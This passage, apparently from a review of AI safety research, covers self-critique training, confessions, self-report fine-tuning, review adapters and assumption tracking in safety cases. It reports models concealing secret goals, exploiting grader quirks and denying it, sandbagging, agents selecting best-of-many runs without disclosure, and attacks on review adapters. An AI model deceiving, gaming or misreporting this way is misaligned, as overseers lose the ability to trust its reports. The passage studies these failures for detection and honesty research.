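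However, these scores came from the verifier. The generator was trained to agree with that verifier and started each round as a copy of it. The result shows that the generator can predict the verifier's scores and revise its work to raise them, but it doesn't show how often both models make the same mistake.

In a different test, graded by human experts, the model kept a pool of proofs for each problem. It criticised each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The experts accepted its solutions to 20 of 24 problems from three competitions as complete. These included solutions to 11 of the 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, where the model scored 118 out of 120 and the best human scored 90.

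The problems a model fails to solve are the better test of whether it flags faults in its own work. Shao and colleagues report that the model "typically identifies the genuine issues" in its proofs of problems it did not fully solve, whereas its proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. This is encouraging, because an author who has failed has the most to gain from hiding it. But the evidence is thin, because the three competitions left only four problems without a full solution, and Shao and colleagues give no figure for how often the model was right about them, only "typically". Each verdict also drew on dozens of separate critiques, far more scrutiny than an agent gives its work in a single pass.

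### From competition proofs to research papers

Competition mathematics problems are well suited to teaching models self-critique, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion and experts largely know what counts as a gap. In mid-2026, models still struggled with harder mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether they could judge advanced proofs and explain their verdicts, and many correct verdicts came with wrong or incomplete reasons. When a verdict counted only if its reasons agreed with those of human experts, the best model scored 65.1 out of 100 overall and 55.8 on invalid proofs.

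Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, took a similar approach to research papers. They collected 989 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and about 23,000 criticisms of them, some by human reviewers and some by a language model. GPT-5.4 then judged each criticism, counting it as good if it rested on correct premises and raised at least moderate doubt about one of the paper's main claims. Only 27% met both conditions, and 45% failed the first.

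They used these labels to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write its own criticisms. The reward balanced precision, the share of the model's criticisms that are both correct and important, with recall, the share of known good criticisms that the model covers. The researchers also removed parts of the reward to see what effect each one had.

| Critic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 11.3% | 29.6% |
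| PaperCritic, full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Reward without the check for correctness | 13.1% | 53.0% |
| Reward without the check for importance | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Reward without credit for covering known faults | 65.0% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, not trained for the task | 29.3% | 73.8% |

Without the check for correctness, the critic found about as many real faults as before, but about 87 of every 100 criticisms were wrong or unimportant, compared with 53 when the check was in place. The loophole that Shao and colleagues closed in mathematics therefore matters at least as much for research papers. Without credit for coverage, the critic made safe points and missed nine-tenths of the known faults. The critic's quality is also limited by that of the model that checks its correctness. Using a weaker checker lowered precision by 27 points and recall by 18.

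Opus 5 found the most faults, but seven in ten of its criticisms were not good enough. The best critic depends on who reads the output. A developer about to release a dangerous model might accept many false alarms to catch one more serious fault, but an editor with a hundred papers to read could not.

Ryu and colleagues also tested the trained critic on material unlike its training data, again comparing it with the same model before training.

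| Material | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in *Nature* and related journals | 34.0% | 76.3% | 30.0% | 49.7% |
| Code changes | 7.7% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| Legal contracts | 13.7% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 37.3% |
| Short stories | – | – | 78.0% | 90.0% |

The critic's skill carried over well from machine learning to physics, biology and medicine. With code and contracts, it found about twice as many of the known faults as it had before training, but the share of its criticisms that were false alarms barely fell. Training had made it better at finding faults in general, but its ability to avoid false alarms depended more on the kind of document.

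An earlier critic, trained on code, gave broadly similar results. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique found a substantial flaw in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when reviewers rechecked flawless-rated answers without a critique. The critic was therefore useful outside the field it had trained on, though about three-quarters of the answers it flagged did not receive a substantially lower rating.

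Ground truth is less reliable for papers than for proofs. When three experts judged whether the same 226 criticisms were good, their verdicts had a correlation of about 0.60, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another. PaperCritic was trained on GPT-5.4's labels, so using GPT-5.4 to grade the final test could have favoured it. PaperCritic still beat Opus 5 and the best open model when a Google model was the grader. In a small comparison, five of seven experts preferred PaperCritic's review to the open model's.

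Researchers have tried related methods on other scientific tasks. In *ReCrit* (2026), a model answers a science question with a fixed answer, criticises its answer and may change it. The reward distinguishes correcting a wrong answer from abandoning a right one, because a model trained only to find faults may reject its own good work. Accuracy after criticism improved for two small models. The method requires knowing which answers are right, and *ReCrit* leaves open-ended tasks to future work because they would need stronger judges. *EvoRubric* (2026) trains models on open-ended writing, which has no answer key. One model proposes criteria for grading a text, and another rejects those that contain errors or make unsupported demands. The method also favours sets of criteria that agree with one another, although models that agree may share a mistake.

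None of these experiments had an agent criticise its own research project. PaperCritic reads only the text of other people's papers, and many of the flaws in agents' work are not visible in the text. An agent that criticises its own project can also check the project's files and logs. To train such an agent the way DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained, a developer would need a verifier that can also read those records, and experts to score many complete projects.

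Training a verifier is harder for purely conceptual arguments, such as the argument that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in ordinary use. Experts may disagree about whether the argument has a flaw, so a verifier trained on their scores would learn their opinions, including any mistaken ones. The evidence so far supports training critics where people can recognise a real fault once someone has pointed it out. That covers much experimental work, but some tasks are hard to supervise partly because people may not recognise a fault even when shown it.

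### Whether better self-critique also speeds up AI

A model that can find its own mistakes can also correct them, so this training makes it more capable. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers, for example, trained it to critique its own work honestly so that it could solve harder problems. McAleese and colleagues raise a narrower worry that a model good at finding bugs could help attackers find weaknesses to exploit, although they did not think their own critic was good enough to matter.

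In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. At three model sizes, the copies trained to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. At the smallest size, the copy trained to judge had an average accuracy of 21.7%, against 20.2% for the copy trained to solve. At the largest, the figures were 38.4% and 38.9%, and the copy trained to judge needed only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers.

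The reverse effect, in which training to solve problems improves judging, was less reliable. When the smallest models judged another model's solutions, training to solve left accuracy at 46%, while training to judge raised it to 62%. But at the largest size, both kinds of training helped about equally, with gains of 4.4 and 5.0 points. Chen and colleagues tested small models on problems with known answers, so their results don't show how much a leading model would gain. The results are still good evidence that training for self-critique affects other abilities.

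Some alignment researchers accept this and still think such training could do more good than harm. They point to habits that help people catch errors, such as rechecking the setup of a problem, tracking which claims depend on which, and asking whether they favour a conclusion because they like it. Language models seem to do these things less than people do. If models get better at complex reasoning but not at catching their own mistakes, people will accept more errors that they can't spot. On this view, self-critique could also make a model behave more consistently. A model about to cheat on a test of its code might notice that cheating conflicts with its instructions and most of its training.

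Supporters also concede that better self-critique would make a system with bad aims pursue them more consistently, and might hide problems that developers would otherwise notice. They expect companies to develop it anyway, because businesses will pay for more reliable systems.

The main dispute in *anti slop interventions*, an online discussion of the proposal to make AI output more reliable, is over how much this would speed up abilities useful for safety research compared with dangerous ones. One participant imagines bringing the useful abilities forward by three days for every day the dangerous ones are brought forward. A critic answers that both would come forward equally, because the main thing current systems must gain before they become dangerous is the ability to form a correct understanding of any complicated subject, and producing fewer convincing errors amounts to the same ability.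 The critic adds that safety researchers who only want better tools could get them by waiting six months.

The defenders reply that errors do more damage in some kinds of research than in others. A company can quickly test whether a proposed change raises its model's score, so it can discard bad ideas even if its AI system is unreliable. Nobody can test as quickly whether a safety method will still work several generations later. Unreliable AI may therefore speed up capabilities while filling safety research with mistakes, and better self-critique would help most where quick tests are missing. One defender compares the choice to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who lives near a cliff. The shoes make the teenager faster but also more alert and a little wiser, so giving them might be reasonable if the teenager is expected to go over the edge sooner or later anyway.

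Another objection is that training might not improve self-critique where safety research needs it. Companies can reward a model for finding real bugs in code because tests reveal them. In conversation, people still tend to reward answers that please them, so a model could become much better at checking its code but hardly more open about weaknesses in its arguments. The experiments so far are consistent with this objection, since all the clear gains come from tasks where someone could reliably judge the faults.

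Chen and colleagues' results support the critics on mathematics, where finding faults and solving problems improved together. They provide little evidence of how much one improves with the other in safety research, which would require a comparison on tasks that have no quick test. The objection hardly applies to disclosing skipped work, because an agent can do that from its own record without learning any new ability.

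## Rewarding an honest report separately from the work

In ordinary training, an agent that admits skipping part of a task can lose reward for it. Take the agent that planned to test three models for honesty but tested only one. Suppose a grader gives its paper 1 point if the work looks complete, 0.4 if the paper admits the gap, and 0 if the grader notices a gap the paper doesn't admit. If the grader notices an unadmitted gap one time in five, staying silent earns 0.8 on average, twice as much as admitting the gap.

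If the developer uses a single reward, encouraging the agent to admit gaps weakens its incentive to finish the work. Admitting a gap would have to earn more than 0.8 to be better rewarded than staying silent, and the agent would then gain little by doing the missing work.

One solution is to score the work and the agent's report on it separately. The agent first submits its work and receives a reward for it, which nothing it admits later can lower. A second prompt then asks for a self-report of what the agent did and failed to do, and a judge scores this report only for honesty.

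The score for the work should also train only the work, and the score for the self-report must train only the self-report. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof and the model's critique of it shared one reward, so the model could score higher by writing an obviously flawed proof and admitting the flaws than by making a serious attempt. If the self-report's score affects only how the model writes self-reports, it gives the model no such incentive to make errors that are easy to admit.

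This arrangement doesn't change the first reward. A paper that hides the gap still scores 0.8, so the model may keep overclaiming in the paper, and a developer who reads only the paper is no better off.

### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

OpenAI introduced one such method, called confessions, in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) and described it as an early proof of concept. In a confession, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, judges whether its answer met each one, and reports any uncertainties and judgement calls. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues compare confessing to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

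A model can fool the judge of its confession, just as it can fool the grader of its work. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually earn more reward anyway. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes its tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it learns to cheat. If it denies this in its confession, the judge might believe the denial half the time. But it could instead show how it cheated, which is easy to describe and check. The honest confession earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time, however hard the original task was.

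OpenAI tested this by having a model write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A deliberately weak judge, which was bad at counting, scored both the letters and the confessions. The model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The confessions still became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly every letter that broke the rule.

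The judge needs no answer key, so OpenAI can add confession training to any RL task, which would be a great advantage in research. However, the argument works best when an agent admits to something specific. If the agent reports that it found nothing wrong, or that the worst fault was trivial, checking the report may be as hard as checking the work. Some researchers therefore expect honesty to stop being the easiest option once models can predict which false accounts a judge will accept.

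It is also unclear how much the training added. Afterwards, the model was more likely to identify bad behaviour as a failure in its confessions, and less likely to say only that it was unsure whether the behaviour had happened. Results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below a score limit.

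In a later discussion, OpenAI's researchers said that the model already confessed quite well before training. They had found no case, before or after training, in which it intentionally left out a fault. An Anthropic researcher concluded that the training had probably made confessions more thorough, but not necessarily by making the model more honest. The OpenAI researchers accepted that this might be true but did not rule out that the model had also become more honest.

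### Learning to admit small mistakes

A clear test of honesty training needs a model that would otherwise lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) set up such a test for their method, self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on written examples instead of a reward. They used GPT-4.1 to produce 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made a short conversation from each answer, 770 in all. In each conversation, the model gives the answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. The model is trained on both the answer and the honest reply, so it learns to make mistakes and then admit them.

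Li and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 four long tasks, each with a secret goal and instructions not to reveal it. In one, the model booked flights for a group of visitors but had to use American Airlines even when it cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

When the researchers later asked about hidden goals, the original model always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely confessed in no more than 1% of the runs without a hidden goal. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks.

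The training examples never mentioned goals or secrets, so the admissions had generalized well beyond simple questions. Two further experiments help explain why.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation. The model then revealed no details of its secret goals on any task. The original model was already honest about such answers, so the examples had little to correct. Training the model to give false answers, without the admissions, cut its accuracy in judging those answers from 99% to 72%. The admissions in the full method therefore had some dishonesty to correct.

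The other experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Most of the effect on secret goals disappeared when the training examples had the model call these answers false, which was correct but contradicted its apparent belief. Much of the effect returned when the examples had it call them true. The method seems to strengthen a habit of reporting what the model believes, even when the belief is mistaken. Training an agent to confess faults it hasn't noticed may therefore teach it little about honesty.

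Self-report fine-tuning did not change how often the model achieved its secret goals or escaped notice by an AI monitor. But it did make the model less likely to follow a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, from 72% of the time to 61%. The developer had also told the model to keep its goal secret, so some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. Li and colleagues think weaker obedience contributed but was probably not the main cause.

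### Whether honesty needs a separate channel

In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared a range of methods across five settings in which models make statements they apparently believe to be false. In three of these settings, the models had been trained to lie. General training on honest answers raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 65%. Training on self-reports alone raised it to 52%, even though the examples were unrelated to the facts the models later lied about. When the researchers asked a model separately whether it had lied, its answers had a discrimination score of 0.82 to 0.88.

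Wang and colleagues also tried to get models to tell the truth inside a block of text between special tags, where training never rewarded a lie. They hoped that models would treat the block like the private reasoning many models write before answering, which often reveals cheating that the answer conceals. In one version, the model learned to write in a different style inside the block. In another, it learned to lie in its ordinary answers while answering the same questions truthfully inside the block.

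Neither version did better than training the model to be honest in general and adding the tags only at test time. Inside the block, models still told lies they had learned elsewhere. Separate scoring removes one reason to lie, but a bad habit learned from the main task can still carry over into the self-report. OpenAI's researchers think their own results are more encouraging for a separate channel, and both groups want larger experiments. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of that month's papers, noted that simple training and prompting beat more complex methods in Anthropic's comparison but judged none of them a real success.

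### A separate set of weights for the report

Confessions and self-report fine-tuning both change the weights the model uses to do its work, so they could in principle make the work worse. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which stays off while the model works. The developer then turns the adapter on and asks for a review of the answer. The review ends in a verdict of pass or fail. The developer removes the review before the conversation continues, so it can't affect later work.

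The training examples had to include information that the model had and an outside reviewer lacked, because an adapter trained on faults anyone could see might only learn to imitate such a reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore wrote two sets of instructions for each task, one neutral and one that invited misbehaviour. If the task was to give feedback on an essay, the second set might tell the model to avoid upsetting the author. Claude was then told which instructions had produced each answer and wrote a review of it. After filtering, 28,321 examples from six models remained, covering 11 topics such as flattery, cheating on tasks and invented statistics.

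The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit the quirks of an imaginary grader and to deny doing so. For example, it added countries' populations in brackets because the grader rewarded them. An outside reader would have no reason to see this as cheating.

| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheating model, without an adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
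| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The cheating model, with the adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The cheating model, with the adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Ordinary Llama had no information about the invented quirks, so its much lower score suggests that the adapter uses information inside the cheating model. The written reviews support this, because they often described the quirk behind an answer. The skill also carried over between topics, since an adapter trained on the cheating model's own answers, without any examples related to reward hacking, had the same 96.0% average.

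There is less evidence that the review has direct access to what the model was computing as it wrote. In the best-scoring version, the adapter is on while the model rereads the whole conversation, so the model recomputes its internal states. The version that keeps the original states scored lower. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported its results with the best of several review prompts.

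Half of the answers in the test contained an exploit. If only 50 in 1,000 did, the best adapter would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the 950 clean answers, so nearly half of its warnings would be false.

The verdicts were less reliable than the reviews. Sometimes the adapter accurately described the exploit in its review, but argued that it was legitimate in this case and passed the answer. A developer who read only the verdict would miss the warning. A hostile user could also manipulate the review. An automated attacker targeting the adapter succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the review prompt stopped the attacker for 50 attempts with a Qwen model, but the same kind of defence didn't help with a Gemma model.

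### Faults a model conceals and faults it doesn't know about

Adapters trained on other topics did very badly at reporting invented statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model flattering a user has some internal sign that it is working against the user's interests, while a model can invent a figure without internally representing it as false. When that happens, the adapter may have no hidden knowledge to reveal.

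OpenAI's confessions had a similar weakness. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. In a small independent reproduction, a researcher investigated the cause using a task in which models wrote five sentences of set lengths. Models without confession training often reported the wrong lengths, but most of the false reports disappeared when the researcher made the models number every word first. The models had misreported the lengths because they had never counted the words, not because they were hiding the true count.

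The same reproduction also produced real concealment in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to confess. The model's confessions stayed honest when it was warned that failed answers would count against it. But when it was explicitly ordered to claim full compliance whatever the truth, only about 3% of its confessions about failed answers were honest.

A developer can investigate a false self-report with a forced check. If an agent wrongly claims to have read every file, the developer can have it list the files it opened, using its record, and then ask again. If the agent now corrects the claim, it probably hadn't checked before. This isn't conclusive, because the request also shows the agent that someone can catch a lie.

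Separate rewards can remove an agent's incentive to conceal faults it knows about, but they give it no information about faults it hasn't noticed. They may also encourage it to guess at faults. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and on some tests the trained model became slightly more likely to confess to things it had not done.

### From deliberate rule-breaking to ordinary research errors

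Most of these tests involve a fault the model could easily identify. In Li and colleagues' tasks, the secret goal was written in the instructions, and the model tended to admit having the goal whether or not it had achieved it. A developer reading a research report needs to know what the agent did, and establishing that may mean reconstructing hours of work from a record. An agent could be honest about its instructions and still misreport which experiment produced a number.

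Another problem with tests that use models trained to lie is that the models may not be lying. A model that has learned to call the sky green may now believe it, or may produce the words by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many such models have not been shown to believe the opposite of what they say, which makes results from them hard to interpret. In a discussion of the paper, they explain that they surveyed seven families of these models and found only limited evidence of such a belief in most of them. Training that makes a model like this say the sky is blue may have corrected its belief without making it more honest. This objection applies less to the adapter test, because the reviews described quirks that the model had concealed.

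Everyday overclaiming may be a collection of separate habits rather than the result of a general willingness to deceive. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually affected their other behaviour in almost the same way as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the models' own knowledge made them only slightly more dishonest about unrelated subjects. If the habits are separate, training a model to admit secret goals might not stop it from calling unfinished work complete.

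Many misleading reports also contain no lie. Anthropic points out in its August 2026 work on lie detectors that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. The agent that described its unfinished conversion of a program as an "additive approach" did this. A confession suits such cases better than a lie detector because the model has to go through the objectives one by one and say whether the work met each. It would help only if those objectives included the one the agent missed. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

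Agents should, in one respect, be more willing to admit ordinary omissions than secret goals, because nobody has told them to hide the omissions. The agents in the Redwood Research post usually admitted skipped work when asked, so honesty training would matter mainly for agents that still deny a fault they know about. The published experiments provide little evidence of how often agents make such denials in research.

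### What developers' published standards ask for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists honesty and transparency among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about. A research agent that met this standard would disclose any comparison it skipped and any doubts it had about the result.

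A new section on human oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec also requires models to make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that models should flag any evidence that they are misaligned or that oversight of them has been compromised. However, the revision reduced the rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions to a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it.

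The revised Spec groups misaligned goals and execution errors as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would separate them, which would also help distinguish faults a model may conceal from those it may not have noticed.

Mowshowitz describes the Spec's values as rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models places more emphasis on character and virtue. Under a rule that errors must be visible, a judge can score something fairly definite, such as whether the report mentions a skipped comparison. An appeal to character could also cover a true but misleading sentence such as "the results cover a single model", but the judge would then have to decide what an honest researcher would have written.

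OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. One difficult case for a research agent is deciding whether to list dozens of small doubts alongside one serious one.

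## Stating untested assumptions

An agent can report everything it did accurately and still mislead its readers if its conclusion depends on a false assumption, or premise, that nobody tested. In the honesty example, the agent found 8 false answers to 400 questions and concluded that the model was honest. If it copied the 8 from the wrong run, anyone who checks its files can find the mistake. But if the model recognised the questions as a test and answered more honestly than usual, the conclusion is wrong even though every check of the files will confirm the 8 false answers.

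In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, the agents improved a program by tuning it on one year's data. The gain over the original program was far larger than any other difference in the study, but it shrank by two thirds on a later year's data. More runs on the first year would not have revealed this, because the problem was the assumption that what worked in one year would work as well in another.

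Sometimes the doubtful assumption is that a higher score means a better method. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes searches in which an agent tries many candidate methods and keeps the one with the best overall score. Even when the score is correct, a candidate can raise it while worsening results for one group or region that matters.

### What a useful statement contains

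A reader can act on a stated assumption if it gives the premise, the conclusions that depend on it, the evidence for it and a test that would refute it. For the honesty paper, the agent could write:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Premise | The model did not recognise the 400 questions as a test. |
| What depends on it | The conclusion that the model is honest. The count of 8 false answers does not depend on it. |
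| Evidence | None so far. Nobody has asked the model whether the questions look like a test. |
| Refuting test | Place the same questions inside ordinary conversations. The premise fails if more than 5% of the answers are false. |

A typical limitations paragraph would instead include a warning that "the results may not generalise to other settings". Even when a researcher isn't using this warning to hide skipped work, readers can't check it, because it doesn't identify the conclusion at risk and no result could show that it was wrong.

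The agent needs to set a threshold for the refuting test in advance, or it can explain away almost any outcome. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses a similar rule in a format for agents' arguments, where each assumption has its own entry listing the claims it supports. Each claim must come with at least one prediction and a criterion for deciding whether the prediction failed, so that agents can't just write something vague.

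Any conclusion depends on a vast number of assumptions, so an agent also has to choose which ones to list. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026), a specification for shared records of research by AI agents, suggests listing premises that are essential to the argument and that some readers might contest. For example, biologists now widely accept that the protein AKT1, when active, can modify other proteins in cells, so stating this would be clutter. But a paper might still need to state its assumption that active AKT1 was present in the right part of the cell under the conditions of its experiment.

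Symposium treats a claim as an assumption if the author uses it without offering evidence. The author must explain what role the assumption plays and why it is plausible. Software can check that the agent wrote an explanation, but not whether the explanation is good. Pratt argues that even a bad explanation is useful because it gives readers a reason to distrust the argument.

### Choosing the best of many runs

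An agent may also rely on a premise that it has good reason to think is false. This happened in InnovationEval, the case study from *Beyond fabrication* in which agents submitted the best of many nearly identical training runs. The research organisation Epoch AI designed it to test whether agents can discover new machine-learning techniques. As Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared the results with those of a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, which came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

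Both agents began the reruns when they struggled to make progress. Selecting the best of many runs can make a useless method look good. Suppose a method performs no better than the existing one on average, and its scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of 20 runs would beat the method's average by about 1.9 points. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* notes that when the existing method is already strong, real differences between candidates are often smaller than this kind of noise.

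A reader who sees only the best score will assume it reflects the method, not the luck of one run. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing for some measures, and Sol's write-up didn't mention reruns at all. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human researchers' gain, but only 15% after they excluded changes outside the task's rules and accounted for its slower training.

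The agents' claims to have found something new were also misleading. Both write-ups described their mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the agents' own reasoning showed they had built on it. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested later, had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training. It based its method on a partial version of theirs without saying so.

Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or inconsistent. Since the transcripts show that the agents understood the effect of the reruns, they should have disclosed the selection as a known fault. A required list of assumptions might still have helped, because an agent would have had to state how many runs it made to support the premise that the gain did not come from choosing among them. It could have given a false number, but omitting the number would have failed the requirement.

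### When sound papers share a premise

A false premise does more damage when many papers depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can be badly overconfident even if every paper behind it is right within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. A reader who treats the papers as independent would conclude that scheming is unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, and all ten would fail if that theory is wrong.

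The effect can be large. Suppose a safe system passes each of ten tests with probability 0.8, an unsafe one passes each with probability 0.4, and the developer starts from even odds. A pass is twice as likely from a safe system, so each one doubles the odds that the system is safe. Ten independent passes multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives 1,024/1,025 = 99.9% confidence in safety.

Now suppose every test relies on the premise that the system can't tell it is being tested, and there is a 20% chance that this is false. If it is false, an unsafe system behaves well during tests and also passes each one with probability 0.8. The chance of ten passes is then

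- 0.8¹⁰ = 0.1074 for a safe system, and
- 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0216 for an unsafe one.

Confidence in safety is 0.1074/(0.1074 + 0.0216), or about 83%. An apparent risk of one in a thousand has become one in six.

The next table shows how confidence grows with the number of passes. In the last column, each test relies on a different premise, and each premise has an independent 20% chance of being false.

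| Tests passed | No doubt about the premise | One shared premise, 20% doubt | Separate premises, 20% doubt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83.3% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 83.3% | 99.996% |

After n passes with a shared premise, confidence is 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ). The last term shrinks towards zero with more passes, but the 0.2 stays, so confidence can never exceed 1/1.2, or 83.3%. The last column assumes the same doubt about each test, yet ten passes give 99.4%. Most of the loss in confidence therefore comes from sharing the premise.

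The developer would gain more by investigating the premise than by running more tests of the same kind. If evidence cut the chance that the premise is false from 20% to 5%, confidence after ten passes would rise to about 95%. Splitting the ten tests into two groups of five that rely on different premises would raise confidence by about as much. If the investigation showed that the premise was false, confidence would fall back to 50%, because the ten passes would no longer distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one.

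A perfect record should also make the developer doubt the premise more. Ten passes are about twice as likely if the premise is false, because unsafe systems then pass as often as safe ones. In this example, this raises the chance that the premise is false from 20% to 33%.

Real cases are more complicated, because the 20% would itself be a guess and a premise can be partly true. It can also be hard to tell which papers depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of shared error. Agents have the same weights and training, and may have learned the same grader's biases. Human reviewers share biases. The research may reuse the same methods and concepts.

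Comparing papers in pairs can miss the connection, because several can be linked even when no two are. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third person sets another coin to heads if the first two match and tails if they don't. Any two of the coins look unrelated, but together they determine the third.

The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably ignore gradient hacking, in which a model steers its own training. If the next model learned to do it, all those papers would become unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers would make the connections simpler, but if an agent chose them, the developer would have to trust its judgement.

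### Recording assumptions and challenges in safety engineering

Engineers in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Assumptions have their own symbol, attached to the part of the argument that relies on them, so a reviewer can trace which claims would lose support if an assumption proved false.

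Some methods also record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it, such as "the model may recognise the test". The team must answer each defeater with evidence, weaken the claim or openly accept the remaining doubt. An unanswered defeater marks part of the safety case as unfinished, unlike an entry in a list of limitations.

Bowkis and colleagues point to a proposal by safety-case specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to map connections in the evidence with Bayesian belief networks. These are diagrams of uncertain claims, with links showing how the probability of one claim depends on others. The ten-test calculation could be drawn as a small network, with the shared premise linked to every test result. The method helps only with premises that someone has included in the diagram.

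Assumptions also need rechecking when circumstances change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends linking each assumption to the claims and evidence it supports, with rules for when a change makes it invalid. It suggests that auditors test these rules by changing something, such as a prompt or an agent's access to a tool, and timing how long the system takes to recognise that earlier conclusions may no longer hold. In safety research, a new model would be such a change.

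A program can do some of this rechecking. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) describes an agent that decides to refund £80 for a faulty product. The decision depends on five premises, including that nobody has already issued a refund and that £80 is within the current limit. The agent stores each premise with a test that software can run again before the refund is issued. If a premise fails its test, the agent must make a new plan or stop. A research agent could store a check for whether a new model recognises its test questions, but software can't directly check the premise that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

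### Requiring agents to list their assumptions

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) presents a system for theoretical physics that makes an agent write down its assumptions before it derives anything. The agent records how it has interpreted the problem, which definitions it will use and where it expects the result to hold. Each later step must cite the assumptions and earlier results it relies on, so a researcher can trace the consequences of any choice.

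Recording the interpretation matters because an agent can produce a sound answer to the wrong question. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) cites Google's AI co-scientist, whose hypotheses were plausible but did not always address the question researchers had asked.

Solver Agent also uses other agents to find missing assumptions. For each step that the main agent considers pivotal, a separate verifier sees only the step and the entries it cites, so a step that needs an unlisted premise should appear not to follow. Another verifier reviews the whole record and is told to look for assumptions that the main agent overlooked or strengthened without saying so. The system withholds the answer until this review succeeds.

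Morgensztern and colleagues used the system to prove a theorem in string theory, and they found it better than ordinary chat interfaces at spotting inconsistencies in their questions. They acknowledge that the system can still miss a choice it made implicitly. A verifier that assumes the same premise may miss it too.

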